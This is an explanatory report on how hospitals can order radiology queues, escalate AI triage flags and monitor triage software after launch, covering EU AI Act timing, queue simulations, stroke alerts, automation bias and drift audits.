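The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers of high-risk AI to supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on it too much. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any given case. The article requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't oblige hospitals to use second readers. It also doesn't specify when radiologists should see an AI result or what they must record when they override it.

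Awareness of automation bias may not help much on its own, since clinicians in earlier experiments followed wrong advice even after a warning. Radiologists' right to override the AI is more useful, provided the hospital's forms and deadlines don't discourage them from using it.

As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date for AI in regulated products as 2 August 2028, and CMS, another law firm, confirms that this includes medical devices. Hospitals must already support AI literacy among staff who use such systems, although the July regulation softened this duty.

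The rules for devices could change again before 2028. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to move AI requirements for devices into the medical device laws. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would then keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful obligations. MedTech Europe, an industry association, reports that governments insisted on keeping both sets of rules. It now hopes to change this through a revision of the device laws. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the European Commission's proposed revision would make the device laws the main framework. The July regulation also lets the Commission limit specific AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection.

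A hospital that signs a five-year contract now will still be using the software in August 2028. It can ask the vendor to commit to meeting Article 14, or whatever requirement replaces it for devices, at no extra charge.

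## Setting queue order and escalation times

On a busy evening, a radiologist may have to choose between a flagged head CT, a scan that a surgeon has marked urgent, and an unflagged scan that has waited two hours. If the department has no written rule, the order depends on whoever is on shift or on the vendor's default settings. Two simulations of chest X-ray queues show how much the rule matters to patients whose findings the software misses.

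### Two simulated X-ray queues

Mauro Annarumma, Giovanni Montana and colleagues used 470,388 chest X-rays from London to build software that rates each image as critical, urgent, non-urgent or normal. They tested it on an independent set of 15,887 images in a simulated queue. Critical X-rays waited an average of 2.7 days for a radiologist's opinion, compared with 11.2 days in practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Artificial Intelligence Shows Potential for Triaging Chest X-rays* (2019). Some of the gain may come from the simulation, because the comparison is between simulated and historical waits.

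The delays behind this average were very uneven. *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* (Chang and Makary, 2024) reports that the median delay for critical X-rays fell from 7.2 hours to 43 minutes. For the average to be 2.7 days when half of these X-rays waited no more than 43 minutes, the other half must have waited more than five days on average.

Missed findings probably explain part of that slow half. Physics World's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest X-rays* reports that the software recognised only 65% of critical X-rays as critical, but it seldom sent the others to the very back of the queue. *Real-Time Triaging of Adult Chest Radiographs* describes 545 images that the software called normal, of which the original reports had classed 5 as critical and 95 as urgent. When radiologists looked again, they judged 4 of the 5 and 36 of the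 95 to be normal. The queue also took account of how long X-rays had already waited, which gives some protection to an image rated too low.

Baltruschat and colleagues studied the longest waits. They modelled one hospital in Hamburg, using the time stamps of 1,408 X-rays and the findings in 600. They then simulated about a million X-rays over 11,000 days. Two radiologists ranked eight findings by urgency, with a collapsed lung first. The software then sorted the queue by the most urgent finding it detected.

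| Queue rule | Collapsed lung, average | Collapsed lung, longest | Fluid around the lung, average | Fluid around the lung, longest | Normal, average | Normal, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 80.5 | 932 | 80.2 | 940 |
| AI order, few false flags | 35.6 | 1,178 | 54.6 | 2,144 | 113.9 | 2,093 |
| AI order, few misses | 36.7 | 1,293 | 63.5 | 2,120 | 101.8 | 2,094 |
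| AI order, few false flags, maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 | 53.2 | 1,357 | 114.4 | 1,412 |
| AI that makes no errors | 30.3 | 320 | 45.4 | 1,016 | 131.5 | 2,087 |

(Turnaround time in minutes, from the X-ray to the final report.)

The software raised few false flags but missed 18% of collapsed lungs. The average turnaround time for a collapsed lung fell by more than half, but the longest rose from about 15 hours to almost 20.

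Making the software more sensitive did not fix this. It then missed only 5% of collapsed lungs, but the longest turnaround time grew to 1,293 minutes. This probably happened because the software raised many more false flags, including on 72% of X-rays without a mass, and all of those images went ahead of the few collapsed lungs it still missed.

The maximum-wait rule worked better. Once an X-ray had waited a set time, it moved to the front whatever the software had found. The longest turnaround time for a collapsed lung fell to 979 minutes, and the average rose by only 3 minutes. But the longest time was still an hour and a half more than when X-rays were read in order of arrival, and for fluid around the lung it was seven hours more. Baltruschat and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the rule solves the problem of missed findings. They also don't give the length of the maximum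 wait, so a hospital can't copy the rule.

A maximum-wait rule only moves a scan to the front of the queue, and a radiologist still has to be available to read it. Even when scans were read in order of arrival, one patient with a collapsed lung waited 890 minutes. The researchers attribute such delays in the real hospital to night shifts, shift changes, breaks and backlogs. The longest wait is also a poor measure for a department to adopt, because it reflects one patient among roughly 38,000 with a collapsed lung. A department would learn more from the share of patients who wait beyond a set limit.

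DI Europe's *AI-Driven Triage Shortens CT Delays for Urgent Emergency Cases* reports that in a newer Stanford study, letting AI order the CT queue raised the share of actionable results delivered within an hour from 48% to 57%. For patients whose scans needed no action, the median wait fell by 5.8 minutes but the 90th percentile rose by 14.5 minutes, so a hospital that tracked only medians would have missed the longer delays among the slowest tenth.

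### Rules for the reading order

#### Flags and scans that a doctor has marked urgent

A doctor who marks a scan urgent has seen the patient, while the software analyzes only the images. A flag should therefore be able to move a scan up the queue, but the lack of a flag should never move it below the priority its doctor requested.

It is harder to decide whether a flagged routine scan should go behind the urgent ones or among them. Suppose that doctors mark 60% of all scans urgent, the software flags 18% of the rest, and one radiologist with 10-minute reads is busy 80% of the time. The priority formula from the earlier worked example gives these average waits:

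| Rule | Marked urgent | Routine, flagged | Routine, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Flagged routine scans after urgent ones | 15.4 | 33.3 | 86.5 |
| Flagged routine scans among urgent ones | 17.3 | 17.3 | 86.5 |

(Minutes.)

Putting flagged routine scans in the urgent class makes each urgent patient wait about 2 minutes longer and each flagged routine patient 16 minutes less. This is worthwhile if half of the flags are true. It works because doctors in this example mark so many scans urgent that the label no longer distinguishes the real emergencies. A department can keep a small, higher-priority class for patients who can't wait at all, such as a stroke patient still on the scanner table or anyone whose doctor has phoned.

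#### One class for all flags, or a ranking

Mastrianni and colleagues note that no universal standard exists for combining several products in one worklist. In their brain-scan example, ranking blocked arteries first delayed the other flagged patients by only about a minute. Ranking therefore adds little delay for other patients when the top product flags few scans, and a department can reserve it for conditions where a delay of minutes changes the treatment. If two products flag the same scan, the scan should take the higher of the two places, as in their model.

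Two or three priority classes are enough for most departments, with scans read in order of arrival within each class. A longer ranking is harder to defend. Baltruschat and colleagues ranked findings by name only. Their list puts fluid above collapsed lung tissue, but they point out that a large area of collapse can endanger a patient more than a small amount of fluid.

#### Interrupting the scan in hand

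Interrupting the radiologist saves a flagged patient a few minutes but disrupts the current read, so the written rule should name the flags that justify an interruption. A suspected blocked artery usually justifies one, because a treatment team may be waiting for the answer. A suspected lung clot in a stable patient can usually wait until the current read ends, unless the radiologist has just started a long one.

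#### A maximum wait for unflagged scans

If the time limit for moving up unflagged scans is too short, most of them reach it and the queue returns to order of arrival. In the example of 1,000 head CTs at a traffic intensity of 0.8, about half of the unflagged scans wait longer than 30 minutes, 29% longer than an hour, 10% longer than two hours and 4% longer than three. A two-hour limit would therefore move up about one unflagged scan in ten, without delaying the flagged scans much.

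Due times can give the same protection without a sudden jump to the front. The department gives every scan a due time, for example 30 minutes after arrival for a flagged scan and 120 minutes for an unflagged one, and the radiologist always opens the scan with the earliest due time. With these times, a newly arrived flagged scan goes ahead of an unflagged one only if the unflagged scan has waited less than 90 minutes, so the longer an unflagged scan waits, the fewer new arrivals can overtake it.

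### When the reporting clock starts

US hospitals already need written rules for urgent findings. Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, require an accredited hospital to define its critical results, name who reports them and to whom, and set its own acceptable time between the "availability and reporting" of a result. The hospital must also check whether staff meet that time. The goals replaced the National Patient Safety Goals without adding requirements, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025).

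The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* makes the physician who interprets the scan responsible for speeding up delivery of the report in an emergency, in a way that reasonably ensures the treating doctor receives it in time. The physician can do this in person or by phone, and a designee can make the call. Electronic messages are acceptable if they document that the recipient has acknowledged them. The College advises recording the date, time, method and recipient. Its advice on urgent communication sets no limit in minutes, and it describes the document as educational, not as a legal standard.

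Both organisations appear to start the clock when a radiologist makes the finding. The College reserves interpretation for physicians, so until one has looked at the scan, there is only a suspicion, not a result to report. A hospital could define an AI flag as a critical result, but doctors would then get urgent calls about flags that are often false.

A clock that starts at the finding, however, misses any delay before a radiologist opens the scan. Suppose the software flags a bleed at 02:00, and the radiologist opens the scan at 05:00 and phones the emergency doctor at 05:05. The hospital reported the result within five minutes, which meets any reasonable limit, but the patient waited three hours after the flag. A department with triage software therefore needs a second clock that runs from the flag until a radiologist opens the scan. The department should record the two intervals separately,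 because delays in opening scans usually call for changes to staffing or queue order, while delays in reporting results usually call for a better way of reaching doctors.

The Joint Commission's goal on clinical alarms is also a useful model. It requires hospitals to decide which alarms matter most and who may change their settings or turn them off. Somebody should have the same authority over AI flags, whether or not they count as clinical alarms.

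### From the flag to a confirmed call

Escalation means passing on an urgent finding, or an alert that nobody has answered, within a set time. For a flagged scan, it can work like this:

1. The system records the time of the flag and sends it to one named radiologist. If it goes to a whole group, each person may assume that someone else has taken it.
2. The radiologist acknowledges the flag, which means accepting responsibility for opening the scan in time. The clock keeps running, since it is easy to click "acknowledge" and then forget.
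3. If nobody acknowledges the flag or opens the scan within the limit, the system hands it to a second radiologist and tells the first, so that they don't both read it.
4. The radiologist who confirms the finding calls the treating doctor. If the doctor doesn't answer within a few minutes, the radiologist calls the next person on a written list, such as the senior doctor in the emergency department.
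5. The person who takes the call repeats the finding back, and the radiologist records the name and time.

If the flag turns out to be false, the radiologist closes it. When the software has already alerted anyone else, the radiologist also has to tell them.

The limit in the third step has to fit the waits that the queue produces. In the simple model with one radiologist, the share of flagged scans that wait longer than $t$ minutes is

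$$P(W_+ > t) = \rho\, e^{-(1-\rho_+)\,t/S},$$

where, in the worked example, the average read time $S$ is 10 minutes, the traffic intensity $\rho$ is 0.8 and the flagged scans' part of it, $\rho_+$, is 0.144. A limit of 10 minutes sounds reasonable, but 34% of flagged scans would exceed it while the radiologist was doing everything right. A limit of 20 minutes would hand over 14%, and one of 30 minutes 6%. If the second radiologist gets a call for every third flag, most of them for scans that the first was about to open, the calls will soon become another source of alert fatigue.

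### Alerts sent straight to the stroke team

A direct alert lets the stroke team prepare early for thrombectomy, in which a specialist removes the clot through a tube inserted into an artery.

The best evidence is a randomised trial at four stroke centres in the Houston area, reported in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023). Every hospital started without the software and switched it on at a randomly chosen time (a stepped-wedge design), which helps to separate the software's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Once it was on, radiologists and stroke doctors received an alert on their phones within minutes of the scan. Among 243 patients with a blocked artery, the time from arrival to puncture fell by 11.2 minutes (95% interval 4.2 to 18.2). Time to treatment with clot-dissolving drugs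 and length of hospital stay did not change.

The alerts came with a secure group chat, so the trial can't show how much of the 11 minutes saved came from detecting the blockage and how much came from putting everyone in one conversation. A hospital might get part of the benefit from the chat alone.

El Rai and colleagues cite a cohort in which time to puncture fell by 23 minutes, and almost all of that saving seems to come from telling the stroke team about the scan 22 minutes sooner. But the cohort was not randomised, so the smaller saving of 11 minutes is safer for planning.

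#### Acting on an unconfirmed flag

The cleared products in Mastrianni's study averaged 92.4% sensitivity and 91.4% specificity. At that accuracy, about 61% of alerts are true if one scan in eight shows a blocked artery. If only 4% of scans show one, about 31% of alerts are true, which is close to the one in three at the Rhode Island hospital.

Even then, the alerts may be worth having. Per 1,000 scans at 4% prevalence, the software sends about 37 true alerts and 83 false ones. If each false alert takes four people away from other work for 15 minutes, they lose 83 hours. The 40 patients with a blocked artery start treatment 11 minutes sooner on average. QuCAD's developers used an estimate that 3.9% of patients end up less disabled for every 15 minutes saved, which would mean about one of the 40 benefits. Many hospitals would accept 83 hours of staff time for that, but fewer would if each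 false alert brought a team in from home at night.

This calculation assumes that a false alert only wastes time. It could do much more harm if the team flew a patient to another hospital, or gave a drug, because of an unchecked flag. The written rule should therefore separate preparation from treatment. Before anyone has confirmed the blockage, the team can open the images, examine the patient and call in staff. An arterial puncture should wait until a radiologist or a stroke specialist qualified to read the scan has confirmed the blockage. A transfer is harder to judge because waiting can also harm the patient, and a small hospital may reasonably book the ambulance while the radiologist is still reading the scan.

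The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter* reports that the College's council approved guidance on AI at its 2026 meeting. The text put to the council, the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recommends against communicating AI outputs unless a qualified physician has made them part of the normal reporting process. It also advises against using triage software for diagnosis unless the practice has made an informed decision to use it outside its intended purpose. But it leaves practices to consider whether other members of the care team can see outputs directly. A hospital can probably send direct stroke alerts under this guidance if the message calls the blockage "suspected" and states that no radiologist has read the scan.

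A team that has come to rely on phone alerts may also relax too soon when none arrives. At a sensitivity of 92.4%, the software misses about one blocked artery in 13. The radiologist could also wrongly assume that the team knows about a blockage because the software flagged it, so the radiologist should call the team about every confirmed blockage, even if the software has already sent an alert.

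### An illustrative night shift with one radiologist

The following schedule is an illustration, and each time limit depends on the assumptions given with it. One radiologist works for ten hours and receives 48 scans, which take 10 minutes each on average, so traffic intensity is 0.8. A second radiologist is on call at home and can open a scan within 10 minutes of a phone call. The scans fall into three groups:

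- Group A has 5% of the scans, or two or three a night. It contains flags for a blocked artery, stroke calls, and patients whose doctor has phoned.
- Group B has 25%, or 12 a night. It contains all other flags and scans that a doctor has marked urgent.
- Group C has the remaining 70%, or about 34 a night.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupts the scan in hand | Yes | No | No |
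| Average wait | Under 1 minute | 11 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Acknowledge within | 3 minutes | Opening the scan counts | Not needed |
| Open within | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours, then moves to group B |
| If the limit passes | Second radiologist | Second radiologist | Second radiologist after another 30 minutes |
| Call the treating doctor | As soon as the finding is visible | Within 10 minutes of the finding | Within 10 minutes of the finding |

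The 5-minute limit for group A is based on the same stroke estimate, in which a 5-minute delay leaves about 1.3% of patients more disabled and a 15-minute delay leaves three times as many. Meeting the limit means interrupting other reads, but group A has so few scans that this happens only about twice a night. A radiologist at the desk can acknowledge the flag in seconds, so three minutes without a response suggests that the radiologist has left the room or is on a call. There is little point in waiting longer before phoning the second radiologist.

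For group B, the schedule assumes that the emergency doctors want a radiologist to look at a suspected bleed or lung clot within half an hour. About 9% of these scans would wait longer, so the second radiologist would get roughly one call a night. If the doctors insisted on 15 minutes, there would be about three calls a night, and the hospital might do better with a second radiologist on site during the busiest hours.

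The 2-hour limit for group C protects patients whose findings the software missed. If half the scans in the group are head CTs, and 1.2% of unflagged head CTs show a bleed, the group contains a missed bleed about one night in five. Around four scans a night would reach the limit and move to group B, where they would lengthen the average wait by about a minute. A 1-hour limit would move 11 scans to group B and nearly double its size.

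Short time limits add up when something goes wrong. Suppose the software takes 3 minutes to flag a lung clot and the first radiologist never opens the scan. A second radiologist gets a call 30 minutes after the flag, opens the scan 10 minutes later, reads it in 10 minutes and reaches the treating doctor 10 minutes after that. Every step is within its limit, but 63 minutes have passed since the scan. A hospital should add up its own limits and ask its emergency doctors whether they can accept the total.

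The schedule also needs a rule for nights when too many scans arrive. When 12 scans are waiting, the radiologist should be free to call in the second radiologist to share the reading, without having to justify it. At 10 minutes each, 12 scans take two hours to read, so the last is likely to reach the limit. At the assumed workload, the queue is that long about 5% of the time. A night that begins with a backlog from the evening will reach that point sooner, and its average waits will be longer than the table shows.

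The software may fail overnight too. Under the College's guidance on AI, practices should plan for outages and tell the people affected. On this shift, the worklist should show scans with no result differently from scans that have a result but no flag. If results stop arriving, the radiologist returns to reading urgent scans first and the rest in order of arrival, and tells the stroke team not to expect alerts.

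## Checking the system after it goes live

Queue rules and time limits depend on how accurate the software is and how radiologists respond to it, and both can change after launch. A hospital can't assume that somebody else has checked whether the software helps patients. Lunde's *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports that only 3 of the AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025 had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

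A monitoring plan starts with a baseline and a silent trial, followed by a staged start and routine review. The baseline and silent trial have to come before launch because once radiologists have seen the flags, nobody can find out how they would have read the same scans without them.

### The baseline and the silent trial

The baseline records how the department performs without the software, including how long scans wait at night and at weekends and how often radiologists miss the finding. It should also count how often technologists phone a radiologist about an alarming scan, because a drop in these calls after launch may mean that technologists have started to rely on the software too. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, describes a hypothetical case in which a technologist notices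 a bleed on a child's head CT but tells nobody, assuming that the triage software will move the scan up. The software is only for adults, and the report comes several hours late.

In a silent trial, the software analyzes every scan and records its flags, but the radiologists reading the scans don't see them. Suppose experts later establish the truth for the 1,000 head CTs of the earlier example:

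| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds that radiologists found | 88 | 7 |
| Bleeds that radiologists missed | 2 | 3 |

The British college recommends calculating an "enhanced detection rate", the number of cases that only the software caught divided by all confirmed cases. Here that is 2 out of 100. The hospital should also count the 7 bleeds that only the radiologists caught, because automation bias could harm those patients. If the software's flags helped radiologists find the 2 extra bleeds but led them to overlook 3 of the 7, the department would miss one more bleed than before.

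A silent trial also shows how many flags to expect per shift, whether every scanner sends its images to the software, and whether flags arrive before a radiologist opens the scan. If most flags arrive too late, the hospital can fix the delay or cancel the purchase.

The trial needs enough patients with the disease to estimate the software's sensitivity precisely. If the software flags 90 of 100 bleeds, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity still runs from about 82% to 95%. Finding 100 bleeds takes 1,000 scans at 10% prevalence and 5,000 at 2%.

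Recording flags that nobody sees raises an ethical problem, because one of them may be the only sign of a bleed that the radiologist missed. A radiologist outside the trial should compare the flags with the signed reports every day and tell the treating doctor about any confirmed miss.

### A staged start

The American College of Radiology advises practices to agree on acceptable performance before they test a product, and allows part of the testing to happen after launch with a small group of users. Adding one feature at a time makes sense because, if waits or errors change, the department knows which feature to suspect. A department could begin by reordering routine scans, then add emergency scans, then show the flag on the workstation, and finally send alerts to treating teams.

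A group of hospitals can also start at randomly chosen times, as the four Houston stroke centres did.

### Routine measures and what they can hide

Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, suggest that hospitals using imaging triage track time to treatment, effects on the queue, overrides, and differences between scanners and sites. Their framework is theoretical. They point out that a change in response time is much easier to link to the software than a change in mortality, which has many other causes.

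| Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Waits for flagged, unflagged and AI-missed cases | Cases that both the software and the radiologist missed, and the few very long waits behind an average |
| Positive predictive value by site and scanner | Missed cases, and changes in how common the disease is |
| Time to acknowledge an alert, by number of earlier alerts in the shift | The effect of workload, and alerts that nobody acknowledged |
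| Override rate by radiologist | Whether the radiologist or the software was right |
| Known misses among unflagged scans | Misses that nobody has noticed |
| Share of scans flagged | A loss of sensitivity, especially when the disease is rare |

Many hospitals will treat the signed report as correct when they calculate positive predictive value, so the result will be the share of flags that radiologists accepted. In the lung-clot study, where rejections fell from 30% to 12%, this figure would have risen from 70% to 88% even if the software had not changed.

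There are often too few flags from a single scanner to interpret its figures. If 10 of a scanner's 20 flags are true, the 95% interval for its positive predictive value runs from 27% to 73%. The department should look at the images before deciding that the scanner is at fault.

Response times can reveal alert fatigue only if the hospital compares alerts sent at the same workload and hour of the shift. An alert that nobody acknowledged should count as a very late response instead of being left out of the average. The hospital should also record when the radiologist opened the scan.

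Override rates can reveal sensitive differences between radiologists, but they don't show whose decisions are more accurate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that female radiologists were 6 percentage points less likely than male radiologists to reject an AI flag for a lung clot. Without independent readings of those scans, nobody can tell which group was right more often.

#### Two quick checks for drift

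Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy, for example because the patients or the scanners have changed. A change in the share of scans flagged can reveal some kinds of drift within days, without anyone having to check the AI's results against confirmed diagnoses. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a case in which a routine software upgrade to a mammography system changed the images, and the recall rate of the unchanged AI tripled to nearly 50%. A new threshold for the upgraded system fixed the problem.

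In the head CT example, a hospital that scans 700 patients a week should expect the AI to flag 18% of them. Chance alone would rarely move the weekly share outside 14% to 22%, so a tripling would be obvious. But if sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the share would drop only to 15%, still within that range. At 2% prevalence, the same loss of sensitivity would lower the share from 11.6% to 11.0%, which nobody would notice.

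To detect a drop in sensitivity, the hospital can count how many of the last 20 bleeds in signed reports the software failed to flag. Software with 90% sensitivity misses 6 or more of 20 about 1% of the time. If sensitivity has fallen to 60%, it misses 6 or more 87% of the time.

### Errors that the software and the radiologist share

Most audits compare the AI result with the signed report and investigate disagreements. In the British college's example audit protocol for collapsed lungs, experts review these disagreements, but a case counts as a true negative whenever the AI result and the report are both negative, even if both missed a collapsed lung.

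This can make a dangerous change look like an improvement. In the silent trial, radiologists found 7 of the 10 unflagged bleeds. Suppose that after launch they trust the software more and find only 4, while everything else stays the same.

| Per 1,000 scans | Silent trial | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements to review | 99 | 96 |
| Software's sensitivity, according to the audit | 92.8% | 95.7% |
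| Software's true sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Bleeds that both miss | 3 | 6 |

In the audit, disagreements fall and the software appears to improve, although the department is missing twice as many of these bleeds. The college says comparisons over time may not need full expert review if the method stays the same. That works for detecting a change in the software, but not if the radiologists' reports used as the standard have changed too.

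Other common sources of information have the same limitation. According to Hall (2026), in *The Reading Room Podcast*, radiologists at Yale can report an AI miss to the vendor with one click, and they use standard phrases in their reports to explain why they rejected a flag. Both practices make disagreements easy to find later, but radiologists can report only the misses they notice.

Later scans can reveal some errors shared by the radiologist and the software, though they are an imperfect standard. In the lung-clot study, radiologists diagnosed some clots that the software did not flag. When these patients had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the software agreed in 54% of cases that the later scan showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

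### Rereading scans without the AI result

Finding errors that the radiologist and the software both made requires rereading scans on which they agreed. The rereaders should not see the AI result or the original report, and they should receive flagged and unflagged scans in random order so that the order doesn't reveal which were flagged.

#### How many unflagged scans to reread

Suppose a hospital rereads $n$ randomly chosen unflagged scans and finds no missed bleeds. The highest miss rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

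$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a sample of 600 scans contains no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. One miss would raise that limit to about 0.8%.

A limit of 0.5% is a share of all unflagged scans, and very few of those show a bleed. In the example, 0.5% of 820 unflagged scans is about 4, so radiologists could be missing 4 of the 10 bleeds that the software failed to flag. At 2% prevalence, 2 in 884 unflagged scans show a bleed, or 0.23%. Radiologists could miss every one of them, and the hospital would probably still find a miss rate within its limit. To show that radiologists find at least half of these bleeds, the hospital would need to reread about 2,650 unflagged scans without finding a miss.

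The rereaders also make mistakes. If they wrongly see a bleed on 1% of healthy scans, they will raise about 6 false alarms in 600 scans, compared with about 2 real misses at the silent-trial rate. A second expert should therefore confirm each suspected miss, also without seeing the AI result. If the rereaders find only 80% of the bleeds the first radiologist missed, the 0.5% limit becomes about 0.6%.

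A hospital can find missed bleeds with much less rereading if the vendor supplies the score behind each result. Under the standard bell-curve model of accuracy, the 96 unflagged scans with scores closest to the threshold contain almost 6 of the 10 unflagged bleeds, far more than 96 scans chosen at random would. The hospital still needs to reread a smaller random sample of the rest, in case the software gives some kinds of bleed scores well below the threshold.

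#### Where the AI was right and where it was wrong

The rereading also shows how accurate the original radiologists were when the AI was right and when it was wrong. After launch in the example, they find 98% of flagged bleeds and 40% of unflagged ones. Bleeds that the software misses are often hard for people to see too, so automation bias doesn't explain the whole gap. In the silent trial, when nobody saw the flags, radiologists found 98% of the bleeds the software flagged and 70% of those it missed. The evidence of automation bias is the fall from 70% to 40% in the share of unflagged bleeds they found.

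To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, the hospital needs about 42 unflagged bleeds from each period. Finding them by rereading every unflagged scan would take about 3,400 rereads per period. Rereading only the scans closest to the threshold would reduce that to about 700, but the hospital would have to collect them from about 7,300 scans instead of 4,200. If rereading a scan only to look for a bleed takes 3 minutes, 700 rereads would take 35 hours. Small hospitals will probably have to pool their scans.

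#### Learning or deference

The same method can separate learning from deference when radiologists reject fewer flags as time passes. Suppose that 88 of every 100 flags are true, and that rejections fall from 30 to 12 in the second year. Here are two ways that could happen:

| Per 100 flags | First year | Second year, learning | Second year, deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags rejected | 30 | 12 | 12 |
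| True flags rejected | 19 | 1 | 8 |
| False flags accepted | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The override rate is the same in both cases, but rereading 100 flags from the second year would probably be enough to tell them apart. Real departments are likely to show a mix of the two, and measuring that mix takes a larger sample.

As with the lung-clot flags, the unflagged scans provide a second test. If radiologists also find fewer bleeds on those scans than before, deference to the AI is a better explanation than learning or fear of a lawsuit.

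### Monitoring programmes in the US and Britain

The American College of Radiology's 2026 guidance recommends continuous monitoring, with regular reports on accuracy, drift and patient subgroups, and a standard log of accepted and rejected AI results. It also encourages practices to compare their results with those of other practices through a registry.

The college runs such a registry, called Assess-AI. It covers brain bleeds, lung clots, blocked brain arteries and several other findings, and lets a hospital compare its figures with national ones, according to the American College of Radiology (2026). Language models extract the diagnosis from each report, and the registry measures how often that diagnosis matches the AI result. Hospitals can then investigate the mismatches. This is a good way to notice when a product performs worse at one hospital than elsewhere, but it can't detect errors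 that appear in both the report and the AI result.

Language models can also misread reports. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), researchers at Thomas Jefferson University used nine models to look for brain bleeds in the reports of 29,766 head CTs. The best model had an area under the curve of 0.78, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Those models are now old, and current ones should do better.

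The college's announcement of the registry's design did not include results on how well the products perform. Four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were preparing to join when Radiology Business published *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. On 1 December 2026, the college also launched an accreditation programme for facilities that use AI (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). It will begin with 10 pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*, 2026).

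In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' monitoring guidance, published in March 2026, asks departments to name a responsible person and to monitor how staff use the software, whether it handles all the right scans promptly, and how accurate it is. Since October 2024, British regulations have required hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and CT scans, with the current version of each. An independent commission has since recommended continuous monitoring of medical AI, and the government is considering its advice, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. commission publishes blueprint for regulating AI in healthcare*.

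The FDA is still working out how AI-equipped devices should be monitored after sale. In draft guidance, it says manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance, as HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports. In late 2025, it asked for public comments on monitoring, including what should trigger a response and how people interact with AI (RAPS, *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*). Industry groups replied that existing quality controls, such as complaint handling, could be used for this (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). Complaints help identify obvious faults, but not bleeds that nobody noticed.

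On 3 December 2026, the healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the project will analyze more than 12 months of hospital data and publish the results on public dashboards. The project is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so a hospital launching triage software now will have to rely on its own checks at first.

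### When to change or pause the system

The hospital should write down its triggers before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the software. These are illustrative:

| Signal | First response |
|---|---|
| The share of scans flagged jumps after a scanner update, and most of the extra flags are false | Hide the flags and ask the vendor for a new threshold |
| Responses slow down after false flags, at the same workload | Use a stricter threshold for pop-ups |
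| Radiologists find fewer unflagged bleeds than in the silent trial | Hide the AI result until they make a first judgement |
| Radiologists accept more false flags | Hide the AI result until they make a first judgement, and make rejecting a flag easier |
| The software missed 6 of the last 20 reported bleeds | Hide the result, warn the readers and investigate the same day |
| Results reach the wrong patient's record, or the software analyzes patients it isn't meant for | Pause the system for all affected scans |
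| Unflagged patients repeatedly wait beyond the limit | Pause reordering until staffing or the queue rule changes |

The British college gives the example of disagreements about collapsed lungs rising from 3% to 8% over two audits, which could prompt a targeted review and closer monitoring. With 100 cases in each audit, that rise could easily be due to chance, but with 300 in each, it probably isn't. A marked fall in disagreements should also prompt a review, because it may mean that radiologists have stopped questioning the software.

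Software that has lost sensitivity can still shorten waits. In the example, when sensitivity falls to 60%, patients with a bleed wait about 24 minutes on average, up from 13 but still well below the 40 minutes without AI. The greater danger is that radiologists reading an unflagged scan may keep trusting the absence of a flag, not knowing that the chance of a bleed has risen from 1.2% to 4.7%. The hospital should therefore hide the AI result from radiologists immediately, but it could keep using the flags to reorder scans for a short time if they still pick out many true bleeds.

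A pause should usually mean returning the software to the silent trial instead of switching it off, so that the hospital keeps collecting the data it needs to understand the fault. Radiologists need to know about the pause, or they may assume that unflagged scans have no urgent findings.

Someone needs the authority to do all this overnight. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, urges hospitals to decide who can take a device offline before the device is introduced. The radiologist on shift should be able to stop using a result at once, and a named senior person should be able to suspend the system for the whole department. Restarting it can wait until daytime, and until the vendor has explained the fault and the software has passed a new silent trial on recent scans, including some from before the problem began.

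The hospital also needs a criterion for removing software that works as designed but doesn't help. If the software hasn't shortened the wait for patients with the disease after a fair trial, the hospital should end the contract, because the false flags and the risk of automation bias come with no benefit.
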